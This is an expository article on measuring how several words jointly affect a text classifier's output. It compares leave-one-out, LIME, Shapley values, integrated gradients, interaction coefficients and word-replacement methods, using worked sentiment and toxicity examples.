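# Measuring the Joint Causal Effect of Several Words on a Text Classifier

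## How the effect of a word on a classifier is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed list of classes. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of internal numbers why it put a given comment in a given class. Researchers therefore often study classifiers by changing words in the text and observing how the output changes. The simplest method changes one word at a time, but many decisions depend on several words together, which may be far apart in the sentence. For these decisions, researchers need to measure the effect of changing all of those words at once.

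### What a classifier takes in and returns

This research repeatedly uses two tasks: deciding whether a review is positive or negative (sentiment classification) and deciding whether a comment is abusive (toxicity detection). Wang and Culotta (2020) worked on both in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. Some of their toxic sentences came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where up to ten people had rated each comment. A comment's score was the share of raters who found it toxic. The researchers labeled a sentence toxic at 0.7 or above and non-toxic at 0.5 or below, so the labels treated as correct in such data summarize human opinion.

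Before the network does anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may split into "sp" and "ending". Changing one word can therefore mean changing two or three tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and after many layers of arithmetic returns one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

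$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k. If the logit for "positive" is 2.94 and the logit for "negative" is 0, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

### Changing the input

To measure a word's effect on a classifier, an experimenter changes the word, leaves the rest of the text as it was, and runs the classifier again. In the study of causation, this is called an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value instead of waiting for it to take that value. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) give the intuition that setting one variable should affect another if the first causes the second, but not if the two merely go together for some other reason.

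Classifiers are unusually good subjects for this. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and the doctor never sees the other outcome. With a classifier the experimenter sees both. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same text, so the two runs differ only in the changed word, and any difference in the output comes from that change. (What to put in the old word's place is a real difficulty, which grows when several words go at once.)

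Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example of how observing an input without intervening on it can mislead. A function has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance and always equal to each other. It returns the first input and ignores the second. Somebody who only observes that the second input is 1 will expect an output of 1, up from the average of 1/2, because the first input must also be 1. Somebody who sets the second input to 1 and draws the first as usual will still expect 1/2, which correctly shows that the second input has no effect. Janzing and colleagues add that "cause" here refers to the inputs and output of the program, not to anything in the world that the inputs describe.

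*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tests the same point in practice, on a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. It compares two rankings of the applicants' features, one from interventions and one from observed correlations. Changing the features at the top of the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more than changing those at the top of the correlational ranking.

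Many words in text data merely correlate with a label. Wang and Culotta give the example of "Spielberg", which appears in positive reviews because many of the director's films were well liked, and of the names of ethnic groups, which appear in toxic comments because those groups are often harassed. *Competency Problems* (2021) notes that "amazing" can also correlate with positive sentiment in a collection of film reviews, though in that case the correlation is legitimate. A correlation in the dataset is not enough to show whether a particular classifier uses the word.

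A large measured effect does not prove that a word is good evidence for the label. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. They found that "Posting" was among the words behind one of its predictions. The word affected the classifier even though it has nothing to do with religion. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

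Wang and Culotta wanted to know whether changing a word would change the *correct* label. They could not have people relabel edited versions of thousands of sentences, so they looked for near-matches already in the data. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin" are both positive, which suggests that the name does not affect the label. Measuring the classifier's own behaviour does not require near-matches, because running it again on an edited sentence takes almost no computation.

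### The effect of one word and of several

Some notation makes this exact. Let v(S) be the classifier's score for a chosen class when the words in S stay and replacements stand in for all the others. With every word in place, v is simply the ordinary score. The single-word effect of word i is the change in the score when a replacement takes the place of i and the rest stays. For a word set S, meaning any combination of words in the text, adjacent or not, the joint effect is

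$$E(S) = v(\text{all words}) - v(\text{all words except } S)$$

and the single-word effect is the special case E({i}). A positive value means that the words supported the class. Some papers subtract the other way round. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, take the score of the changed text minus the score of the original, so their effect is negative where E is positive.

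The calculation below uses invented scores for the sentence "An interesting and important film", adapted from *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023).

| Words replaced | Probability of "positive" | Effect E |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | – |
| "interesting" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "important" | 0.91 | 0.04 |
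| both | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Either adjective alone is enough to keep this imaginary classifier confident, so removing only one has little effect. The two single-word effects add up to 0.09, while the joint effect is 0.65. The difference of 0.56 is the interaction between the words.

Song and colleagues measure the effects of whole word sets this way in both sentiment and toxicity data. The same idea underlies much older work on single features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods all start from a function like v(S). The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they examine, and how they summarize the many values of v in a readable form.

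### Measures of change

The table uses the drop in probability, which is easy to read but compresses differences near 0 and 1. A score of 0.999 can hardly rise, and lowering it to 0.99 takes a large change inside the network. Many researchers therefore use logits or the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which for a two-class classifier equals the difference between its two logits. In log-odds, the effects in the table become 0.75, 0.63 and 3.79. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers them by only 0.4, although the second fall is eleven times as large in probability.

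A distance between output distributions covers all the classes at once. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this equals the size of the drop, which is 0.65 for the pair in the table. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare a classifier's outputs before and after removing one of its attention weights, which are internal values that set how much each part of the text counts. This divergence averages the two output distributions, measures how far each is from that average with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another), and takes the mean of the two results. Song and colleagues give their measure the same name, but their printed formula compares the two outputs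 directly instead of comparing each with the average. For the pair of adjectives, the standard formula gives 0.26 and has a maximum of 0.69, while the printed one gives 1.23 and has no maximum. Neither formula shows the direction of the change, so a word that held the prediction back can score as high as one that supported it.

The crudest measure is the label flip, which records only whether the predicted class changes. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024) applies it to models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Each pair of original and changed text scores 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise, and the average over many pairs is the causal effect. Balkır and colleagues use flips to distinguish two ways a word can be important. A word is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the prediction, and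 sufficient to the extent that the prediction stays the same when other words change. For a perfect hate-speech detector, "women" in "I hate women" should be fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but less sufficient, since mentioning women is not hateful. To reduce the number of model runs, their estimate also changes some of the other words, and it gives more weight to texts with few changes.

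With only two classes, probability, log-odds and both kinds of distance give the same ranking of the word sets that lower a given sentence's score, because each measure grows as the score moves further from where it started. The measures differ when someone adds effects together or compares one sentence with another. Counting only flips loses more information. In the example, it records no effect for replacing either adjective alone.

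### Four methods that score single words

An attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. Four ways of computing attributions are common in work on word sets.

**Leave-one-out** measures the single-word effect directly by removing each word in turn and recording the drop in the classifier's score. A text of n words needs n + 1 runs. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) was an early application to sentiment classifiers, and it recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, which means that removing the word made the correct label more likely. One example is "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a negative word in a positive review. *AISA* (2026) applies the method to a classifier of narratives from highway-construction safety,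 but uses the probability of the predicted class as the score. A negative score there means that removing the word made the predicted class more likely, whether or not the prediction was correct.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, deletes random selections of words from a text, runs the classifier on each resulting copy, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fitted function is a surrogate, meaning that it approximates the classifier near that one text, and its coefficients are the word scores. The user chooses the number of runs. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 runs took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier that needs fairly little computation. They also warn that a linear surrogate may not match the classifier's behaviour if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text.

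**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Imagine building up the text by adding its words in some order to a version made only of replacements. Each word gets credit for the change in score at the moment it goes in, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

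If only the two adjectives in the film sentence can be removed, adding "interesting" first raises the classifier's output by 0.61 (from 0.30 to 0.91), and adding it second raises the output by 0.05 (from 0.90 to 0.95). The average of these increases is 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.32 for "important". The two values add up to the joint effect of 0.65, whereas leave-one-out gave the words 0.05 and 0.04.

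Computing the sum exactly requires v for all 2^n subsets of words, which takes about a million runs for twenty words. In practice, people sample some of the orders, at roughly n runs per order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, a family of Shapley value estimates. The best-known one for arbitrary models, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with the weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. It needs fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy. Janzing and colleagues object to Lundberg and Lee's definition of v because it uses observed rather than interventional averages. In their two-input example, with both inputs at 1, that definition gives a Shapley value of 1/4 to the input that the model ignores.

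**Integrated gradients** works inside the network and so needs access to its weights. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′, for text usually an all-zero embedding, and move in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way they add up the gradient, the rate at which the score F changes as each number in the embedding changes:

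$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's score combines the results for the numbers in its embedding. Before they are combined, these results add up exactly to the difference in output between the real input and the baseline. The computation takes 20 to 300 gradient calls regardless of text length, which is relatively little computation for a long document. But the points along the line between the baseline and the real input don't correspond to actual sentences, so the score doesn't measure the effect of swapping one word for another.

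Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a very simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit for the output because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

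## Why single-word scores miss words that act together

Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give each word one number. But describing how a classifier treats a pair of words takes four numbers: its output with both words in place, without the first, without the second, and without either. Two word scores can't represent all four outputs, so two classifiers that treat the pair quite differently can produce the same word scores.

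### Three patterns

The table gives invented scores for three short texts if the experimenter replaces only the two words named in each column. The film sentence comes from the previous section, but a different imaginary classifier scores it here. The other two texts are "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), and "I hate women". The score is the probability of "positive" for the first two texts and of "hateful" for the third.

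| | "interesting", "important" | "never", "fails" | "hate", "women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both words | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score without the first | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score without the second | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score without both | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Single-word effects | 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Joint effect | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Interaction | 0.50 | −1.30 | −0.80 |

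The two adjectives are redundant, as in the previous section, so leave-one-out ranks both near the bottom even though removing both lowers the score by 0.55. Song and colleagues point out that missing this causes a practical problem. If a program reverses the meaning of the review by changing only "interesting" to "boring", the new review calls the film boring and important. That sentence contradicts itself and is a poor example of a negative review.

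Negation causes the opposite error, in which single-word effects overstate the joint effect. Removing "never" leaves a text in which her acting fails to impress, and the score drops to 0.10. Removing both words leaves mild praise, which scores 0.80. The single-word effects add up to 1.40, which is more than a probability can fall, while the joint effect is only 0.10. Kang and colleagues note that methods which score words separately attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", even though "fails" is a negative word. A search for the word set with the largest joint effect would miss this pair, because any single word with an effect above 0.10 would rank higher. To find the pair, a search would have to rank sets by the size of their interaction.

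In "I hate women", the imaginary classifier needs both "hate" and "women", like a logical "and". Each word's individual effect is 0.80, and so is their joint effect. The single-word scores correctly show that both words matter, but adding them counts the same fall twice.

### What Shapley values recover

Shapley values handle redundant words better than leave-one-out because they also use the score with both words removed. With the new scores for the film sentence, "interesting" adds 0.53 when it is added first and 0.03 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.28. The Shapley value of "important" is 0.27.

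Both adjectives now stand out, but you can't tell from their Shapley values that either one alone is enough for a high score. A classifier that starts at 0.40 and simply adds 0.28 for "interesting" and 0.27 for "important" would have the same Shapley values. Removing "interesting" would lower that classifier's score to 0.67, while the score in the table only falls to 0.92. So you can't use Shapley values alone to predict how deleting one word will change the score.

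The result is worse for the negated sentence. The Shapley values are 0.15 for "never" and −0.05 for "fails", both close to zero, although removing either word turns a positive prediction into a negative one. If the score without "fails" were 0.20 instead of 0.30, the Shapley value of "fails" would be exactly zero. The calculation is exact for two words, so approximation error can't explain this. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows the same problem for classifiers in general. Exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that matters to the prediction and non-zero for an irrelevant one, and they can rank the irrelevant feature higher.

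The values for "hate" and "women" are 0.40 each, which avoids the double counting but understates the effect of removing either word. *Shapley Sets* (2023) shows the same problem in a small mathematical example. The function is x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the features are independent with an average of zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). All three features get a Shapley value of 1, although changing x₂ or x₃ changes the output twice as much as changing x₁. To fix this, the paper treats x₂ and x₃ as one group with a single score.

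*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a stronger example, in which each of d features is assigned exactly 1/d of the output, whatever its value. According to the paper, Shapley values make sense for additive models, where each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others. For non-additive models, the paper describes them as uninformative to anyone who wants to know which change to the input would change the prediction most.

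Choosing which features to train on raises a similar difficulty. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain of variables in which the first influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. Once the third is known, the first adds nothing to a prediction. The first variable can still get a positive Shapley value, because that value is an average that includes cases where the third is missing.

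### A formula for interactions

For a set of any size, the usual definition of an interaction is the Möbius coefficient, also called the Harsanyi dividend. It takes the score with only the words in S kept and subtracts everything that smaller sets already account for:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For one word this is v({i}) − v(∅), the gain from adding the word to a text made only of replacements. For a pair it is v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). The coefficients of all the sets, including the empty one, add up to the score of the full text. In the three examples they are:

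| | "interesting", "important" | "never", "fails" | "hate", "women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.53 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second word | 0.52 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Pair | −0.50 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

These numbers distinguish the three patterns. Each adjective makes the prediction more positive, and the pair coefficient subtracts the overlap between their effects. "Never" and "fails" each make the prediction more negative on their own but make it positive together. "Hate" and "women" affect the prediction only when both are present.

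Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, recommend the following form of the Shapley value as the more intuitive one. The single-word effect has a matching form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|} \qquad\qquad E(\{i\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S)$$

Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the words in it, while leave-one-out gives each word the full amount. Leave-one-out therefore counts the 0.80 for "hate" and "women" twice. It also scores the adjectives near zero, because each loses the full 0.50 of duplicated praise instead of half.

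When words interact, single-word scores absorb the interaction, and it can't be recovered from those scores. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can reliably test hypotheses about a class of models only if no model in the class has interactions. They also prove that an extension that scores sets of up to k features is reliable only if there are no interactions among k + 1 or more features. Scoring pairs therefore still fails to isolate the joint effect of three words.

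The pair coefficients have the opposite sign to the interactions in the first table, which can cause confusion when comparing papers. The Möbius coefficient counts words kept. Once one adjective is in place, the other adds 0.02 or 0.03 instead of more than 0.5, so the interaction is negative. The interaction computed from E counts words removed. Taking out "interesting" costs 0.03, and then taking out "important" costs another 0.52 instead of 0.02, so the interaction is positive. Both describe the same redundancy. With N for all the words in the text, the algebra is:

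$$E(\{i,j\}) - E(\{i\}) - E(\{j\}) = -\big[v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) - v(N\setminus\{j\}) + v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\big]$$

If the text has only two replaceable words, the bracket is exactly m({i,j}). The sign reverses for sets with an even number of words and stays the same for odd ones. In longer texts, m and E can also differ in size, because m starts with all the other words replaced and E starts with all of them in place.

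### Necessary words and sufficient words

The two kinds of importance from the previous section also describe these patterns. Each adjective in the film sentence is sufficient for a positive prediction, but neither is necessary. "Hate" and "women" are both necessary, but neither is sufficient. A single score per word combines necessity and sufficiency, and Balkır and colleagues show what this hides in real classifiers.

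They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using labels either for hate speech or for abuse in general. They then measured the necessity and sufficiency of "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful test sentences, along with SHAP and LIME scores for the same words. Finally they counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups. Three of their results have almost the same SHAP score:

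| Training labels and word | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta hate labels, "women" | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Davidson abuse labels, "Muslims" | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Founta abuse labels, "Muslims" | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |

The classifier in the top row behaves roughly as it should, since it needs something hateful as well as the word "women" to flag a sentence. In the bottom row, "Muslims" is usually enough without any hateful context. Sufficiency distinguishes the two cases, but SHAP doesn't. LIME did no better. It gave "Muslims" an average score of about zero in one classifier that flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. The test sentences came from hand-written templates and the SHAP scores varied a good deal between them, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap in the last column.

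*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies the same two ideas, necessity and sufficiency, to the correct label instead of the classifier's prediction. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when another word that fits the context replaces the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label produces the label in question. Both depend on the rest of the text, so an overall figure is an average over contexts. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because whether it makes a review negative depends on what it negates.

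Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model should ignore the director's name but has to use "not" in combination with other words. This makes words like "not" hard to test. To find out whether a model treats a word as sufficient, an experimenter must keep the word and change the words around it, but the new words have effects of their own.

One example comes from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models tend to answer "yes" whenever the sentences share most of their words, so researchers test them on pairs with high overlap where the answer is "no". RoBERTa-large, a widely used language model, got 56.2% of such pairs right in one test collection and 93.6% in another. Overlap alone can't explain the low score, because the harder collection also required the model to understand passive sentences and words like "probably", which were rare in its training data.

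In another experiment, the researchers erased features from the model's internal representation. Erasing a meaningless punctuation mark that they had planted in the training data did not significantly change accuracy, but erasing word overlap lowered it sharply. Their explanation is that erasing a necessary feature also destroys the combinations it belongs to.

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) turns these ideas into a training method. It estimates the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient, and trains the classifier's last layer to give more weight to features with high estimates. These features are numbers in the network's final representation of the text, not words. The method also scores one feature at a time, so it shares the weakness of other single scores. A redundant feature gets a low value because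 removing it doesn't change the label.

### Why phrases are not enough

One response is to score phrases as well as single words. Phrases are easy to read, and a 20-word text has only 210 runs of adjacent words, compared with more than a million sets of words. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) introduced one such method, HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the parts interact most weakly, until only single words remain.

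Phrases work well for "never fails" because the two words are adjacent. They also work for "interesting and important", though they must include "and". But in "an interesting but overlong and badly acted, though important, film", the shortest phrase containing both "interesting" and "important" also contains two criticisms. Replacing that phrase removes praise and criticism together, and their effects partly cancel.

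Tasks that compare two texts make this worse, because the words that matter are often in different texts. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, give an example in which one sentence mentions an available buffet and the other says that a place "has a" buffet. The classifier's answer depends on matching "available" with "has a". A method that merges only adjacent words can group them only after merging nearly everything in between. *PE* (2024) likewise warns that phrases may lose long-range dependencies, and it builds its groups from words anywhere in the text.

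Ju and colleagues' method starts with each word as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most strongly, wherever they are in the text. It measures interaction as the absolute change in one group's score when the other group is removed, so increases and decreases count equally.

The method was tested on BERT classifiers for film-review sentiment and for sentence pairs. The test removes the 10% or 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Averaged over both tasks, both percentages and two ways of removing words, the fall was 62.8 percentage points for the method, compared with 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE and 52.5 for leave-one-out.

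HEDGE differs from the other method in more than adjacency, so the gap between 62.8 and 54.7 doesn't isolate adjacency's effect. A fairer comparison is between two versions of the other method, one unrestricted and one that could merge only neighbouring groups. Accuracy fell faster with the unrestricted version on both tasks, at every percentage of words removed. The restricted version still beat single-word scores, so phrases capture part of the joint influence.

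Another shortcut is to add up the scores of single words to score a larger unit. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, describe this as one way to score whole sentences; the other is to remove each sentence and measure the effect directly. The two methods can disagree. In an imaginary film review with three admiring adjectives, the score stays at 0.95 as long as one of them remains and falls to 0.40 when all three are removed. Each adjective has a Shapley value of about 0.18, so two of them add up to about 0.37, but the joint effect of removing those two is zero because the third is still there.

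### Comparing words, pairs and phrases

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, test whether explanations built from combinations of words work better in practice. They compare explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of phrases (which they call spans). The study is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026).

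Both tasks give the classifier a two-part input. One task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the other is to check a claim against evidence. Every pair has one member in each part of the input. A typical phrase pair is "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

Sun and colleagues used two classifiers, based on BERT and BART, and three ways of computing scores: Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. Across two tasks, this made twelve comparisons. Phrase pairs contain more tokens than the other types, so the researchers gave each type the same number of tokens to remove or keep.

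Comprehensiveness measures how often the prediction changes when the chosen tokens are removed. Single tokens scored best on it in seven of the twelve comparisons, and token pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs never scored best, probably because some of their limited number of tokens are words that make the phrase readable but don't affect the prediction. Sufficiency measures how often the chosen tokens alone preserve the prediction. Phrase pairs scored best on it in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. But on the fact-checking task, neither kind of pair reliably beat tokens chosen at random.

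The researchers also trained a second model to predict the classifier's answers, with the explanations marked in its input. Marking phrase pairs helped most in nine of the twelve comparisons, raising the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by up to 7.9 points over a model without explanations. Phrase pairs and token pairs also matched human annotations better than single tokens did.

The comprehensiveness test removes many tokens at once, so it treats a list of high-scoring single tokens as a set. The result shows that such lists often contain enough of the right words to change the prediction, but it is not evidence that words act separately. The study also doesn't test pairs within one sentence, such as the two adjectives in the film review, because every pair it uses crosses from one part of the input to the other.

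Another experiment in the thesis suggests that the value of pairs depends on the task. Sun and collaborators used each type of explanation to guide a model in writing reasons for its answers. Token pairs and phrase pairs made the written reasons more faithful to the model than single tokens did when the task was to compare two sentences, but single tokens worked best for picking the more sensible of two statements.

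### The case for single-word scores

Single-word scores take much less computation than joint scores. Leave-one-out on a review of 100 words takes 101 runs of the classifier, and measuring every pair as well takes another 4,950. Kang and colleagues point out that the computation needed to list all sets of up to d words grows with the d-th power of the text's length, and that existing benchmarks for interaction scores only go up to about 20 inputs. The number of attribution scores needed for the merging method of Ju and colleagues grows with the square of the length, so they used only simple ways of computing each score.

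A list of 100 word scores is also easier to read than a table of thousands of pairs. Sun and colleagues measured how evenly each type of explanation spreads its scores, on the theory that an explanation is easier to read when a few items stand out. Token pairs were the most complex by this measure, while single tokens and phrase pairs were about equal. But when Zafar and colleagues asked people to label long texts with the help of either highlighted words or highlighted sentences, those who saw sentences were more accurate and took no longer.

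There is good evidence that single-word scores are often close enough. LIME, which fits a purely additive function, beat HEDGE in the tests by Ju and colleagues even though HEDGE looks for interactions. Kang and colleagues found that a small number of interactions usually drive a model's output, and that most of these involve fewer than five inputs. For many texts, then, most words really do contribute separately or hardly at all. (How much accuracy a surrogate gains by including interactions is a separate question, covered later.)

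Enouen and Liu propose testing whether additive scores are adequate by training a model that can only add up separate contributions from each feature, then comparing its accuracy with that of the original model. If the additive model is as accurate, Shapley values for that dataset are generally trustworthy. If it is clearly less accurate, the original model is probably using interactions that the scores don't show.

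On tabular data, additive models with at most pairwise terms often perform as well as the best alternatives. Enouen and Liu say the performance gap is still very large for images and language, but they demonstrate it with photographs of birds and note that few people have studied the question for text. A good result in this comparison also describes only the dataset as a whole. A sentiment classifier could do well because most reviews contain no double negatives, and its word scores for "never fails to impress" would still be wrong.

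## Replacing several words at once

To measure a joint effect, an experimenter must either replace the removed words or close the gap and leave a shorter text. The formula for E(S) allows both options, so two people can remove the same words from the same sentence, run the same classifier, and get quite different effects because they handled the gaps differently.

### Six replacement methods

The sentence "The plot is gripping from the first scene and the ending is moving" has 13 words. Its two words of praise, "gripping" and "moving", have eight words between them. The table shows six ways to remove both at once.

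| Method | What the classifier receives | What the joint effect compares the original with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot is from the first scene and the ending is" | A shorter text without the two words |
| Mask token | "The plot is (mask) from the first scene and the ending is (mask)" | A text that marks where two words stood but not which words |
| Zero embedding | All 13 positions, with zeros as the embeddings of the two words | A text in which two positions have no content of their own |
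| Attention mask | The original text, with the two words hidden from all the others | The same text processed without the two words |
| Antonym | "The plot is dull from the first scene and the ending is unmoving" | A text with the opposite meaning in both places |
| Averaged substitutes | Many texts, such as "The plot is clear from the first scene and the ending is happy" | The words that usually appear in such a sentence |

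Deletion is the simplest method, but it changes more than two places in the input. Every word after "gripping" moves one position earlier, and the result is often ungrammatical. For this reason, *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposed sampling likely substitutes instead.

The mask token comes from the pretraining of models like BERT, which learn by guessing hidden words from the words around them. Some researchers instead use the unknown-word token, or the padding token that fills short texts up to a common length. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, call replacing words with the padding token "zero erasure" because that token is number zero in BERT's vocabulary. The name can be confused with setting an embedding to zeros, which is a different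 operation.

To use zero embeddings, the experimenter lets the network look up the embeddings as usual and then overwrites two of them with zeros. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies each embedding by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens a token without changing the direction of its embedding.

An attention mask hides the two words further inside the network. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most current language models, each token's representation draws information from the other tokens through attention weights. The experimenter sets the weights on the two words to zero and rescales the rest so that they still sum to one. All other words keep their positions.

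Masked words can still affect the result if the classifier averages the final representations of all tokens. Berman and colleagues found a related problem in a classifier of DNA sequences. When every token was masked, the classifier should have assigned roughly equal probability to all classes, but it didn't until they applied the mask again just before averaging.

### What goes wrong with antonyms

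Replacing a word with its antonym removes evidence for a class and also adds evidence against it. Suppose a classifier gives the original sentence a score of 0.95, the version with two masks 0.55, and the version with two antonyms 0.04. The joint effect is 0.40 with masks and 0.91 with antonyms. Both values are correct, but they shouldn't appear in the same ranking because they measure different changes.

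Many words, such as "Spielberg" and "film", have no antonym, so a search that relies on antonyms can never include them. In "I hate women", a program might replace "women" with "men", which doesn't show how the classifier responds when the sentence mentions no group. Words with several senses can also cause errors, because a thesaurus that ignores context could offer "stationary" as the opposite of "moving" even where "moving" means "touching".

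Replacing words with their antonyms can also make the text ungrammatical. Changing "interesting" to "boring" in "an interesting film" gives "an boring film", so the program must also edit a word outside the set. Replacing "never" and "fails" in "never fails to impress" gives "always succeeds to impress", which is ungrammatical and means the same as the original. Each replacement alone reverses the meaning, but the two together restore it, so the joint effect should be near zero even if the classifier is perfectly accurate.

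Replacing words can also change the meaning of the words that stay. The phrase "from the first scene" strengthens the praise in "gripping from the first scene" and the criticism in "dull from the first scene". The measured effect then includes this change in the meaning of words that the experimenter didn't replace, which is a form of confounding (covered later).

Asking a language model to rewrite the whole sentence avoids the broken grammar but gives up control over what changes. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of editing a text to change a BERT classifier's decision. Established methods that use the classifier's internals to substitute words usually changed the decision. Rewrites by large language models sounded more natural but often left the decision unchanged.

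### Inputs unlike the training data

Most replacement methods produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on, and a classifier's output on them can be erratic. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with a padding token lowered this to 0.890. The comma has no bearing on whether the film is fun, so the probability probably dropped because the changed sentence is out-of-distribution.

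The problem grows with the number of replaced words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how far the accuracy of three BERT classifiers falls when words disappear:

| Task | One token deleted | About half the words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 3.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4.9 points | 25.7 points |
| Questions about a long passage | 1.1 points | 17.9 points |

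Part of the fall in the last column occurs because half a review contains less information than a whole one. Accuracy alone can't separate that loss from the effect of strange input.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that BERT-style models are usually pretrained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, then fine-tuned for classification with none masked. Fine-tuning is therefore likely to erase what the model learned about the mask token. Masking several words in a short text can also exceed the pretraining rate. Two masks are 15% of the 13-word sentence above, but a third of a six-word sentence.

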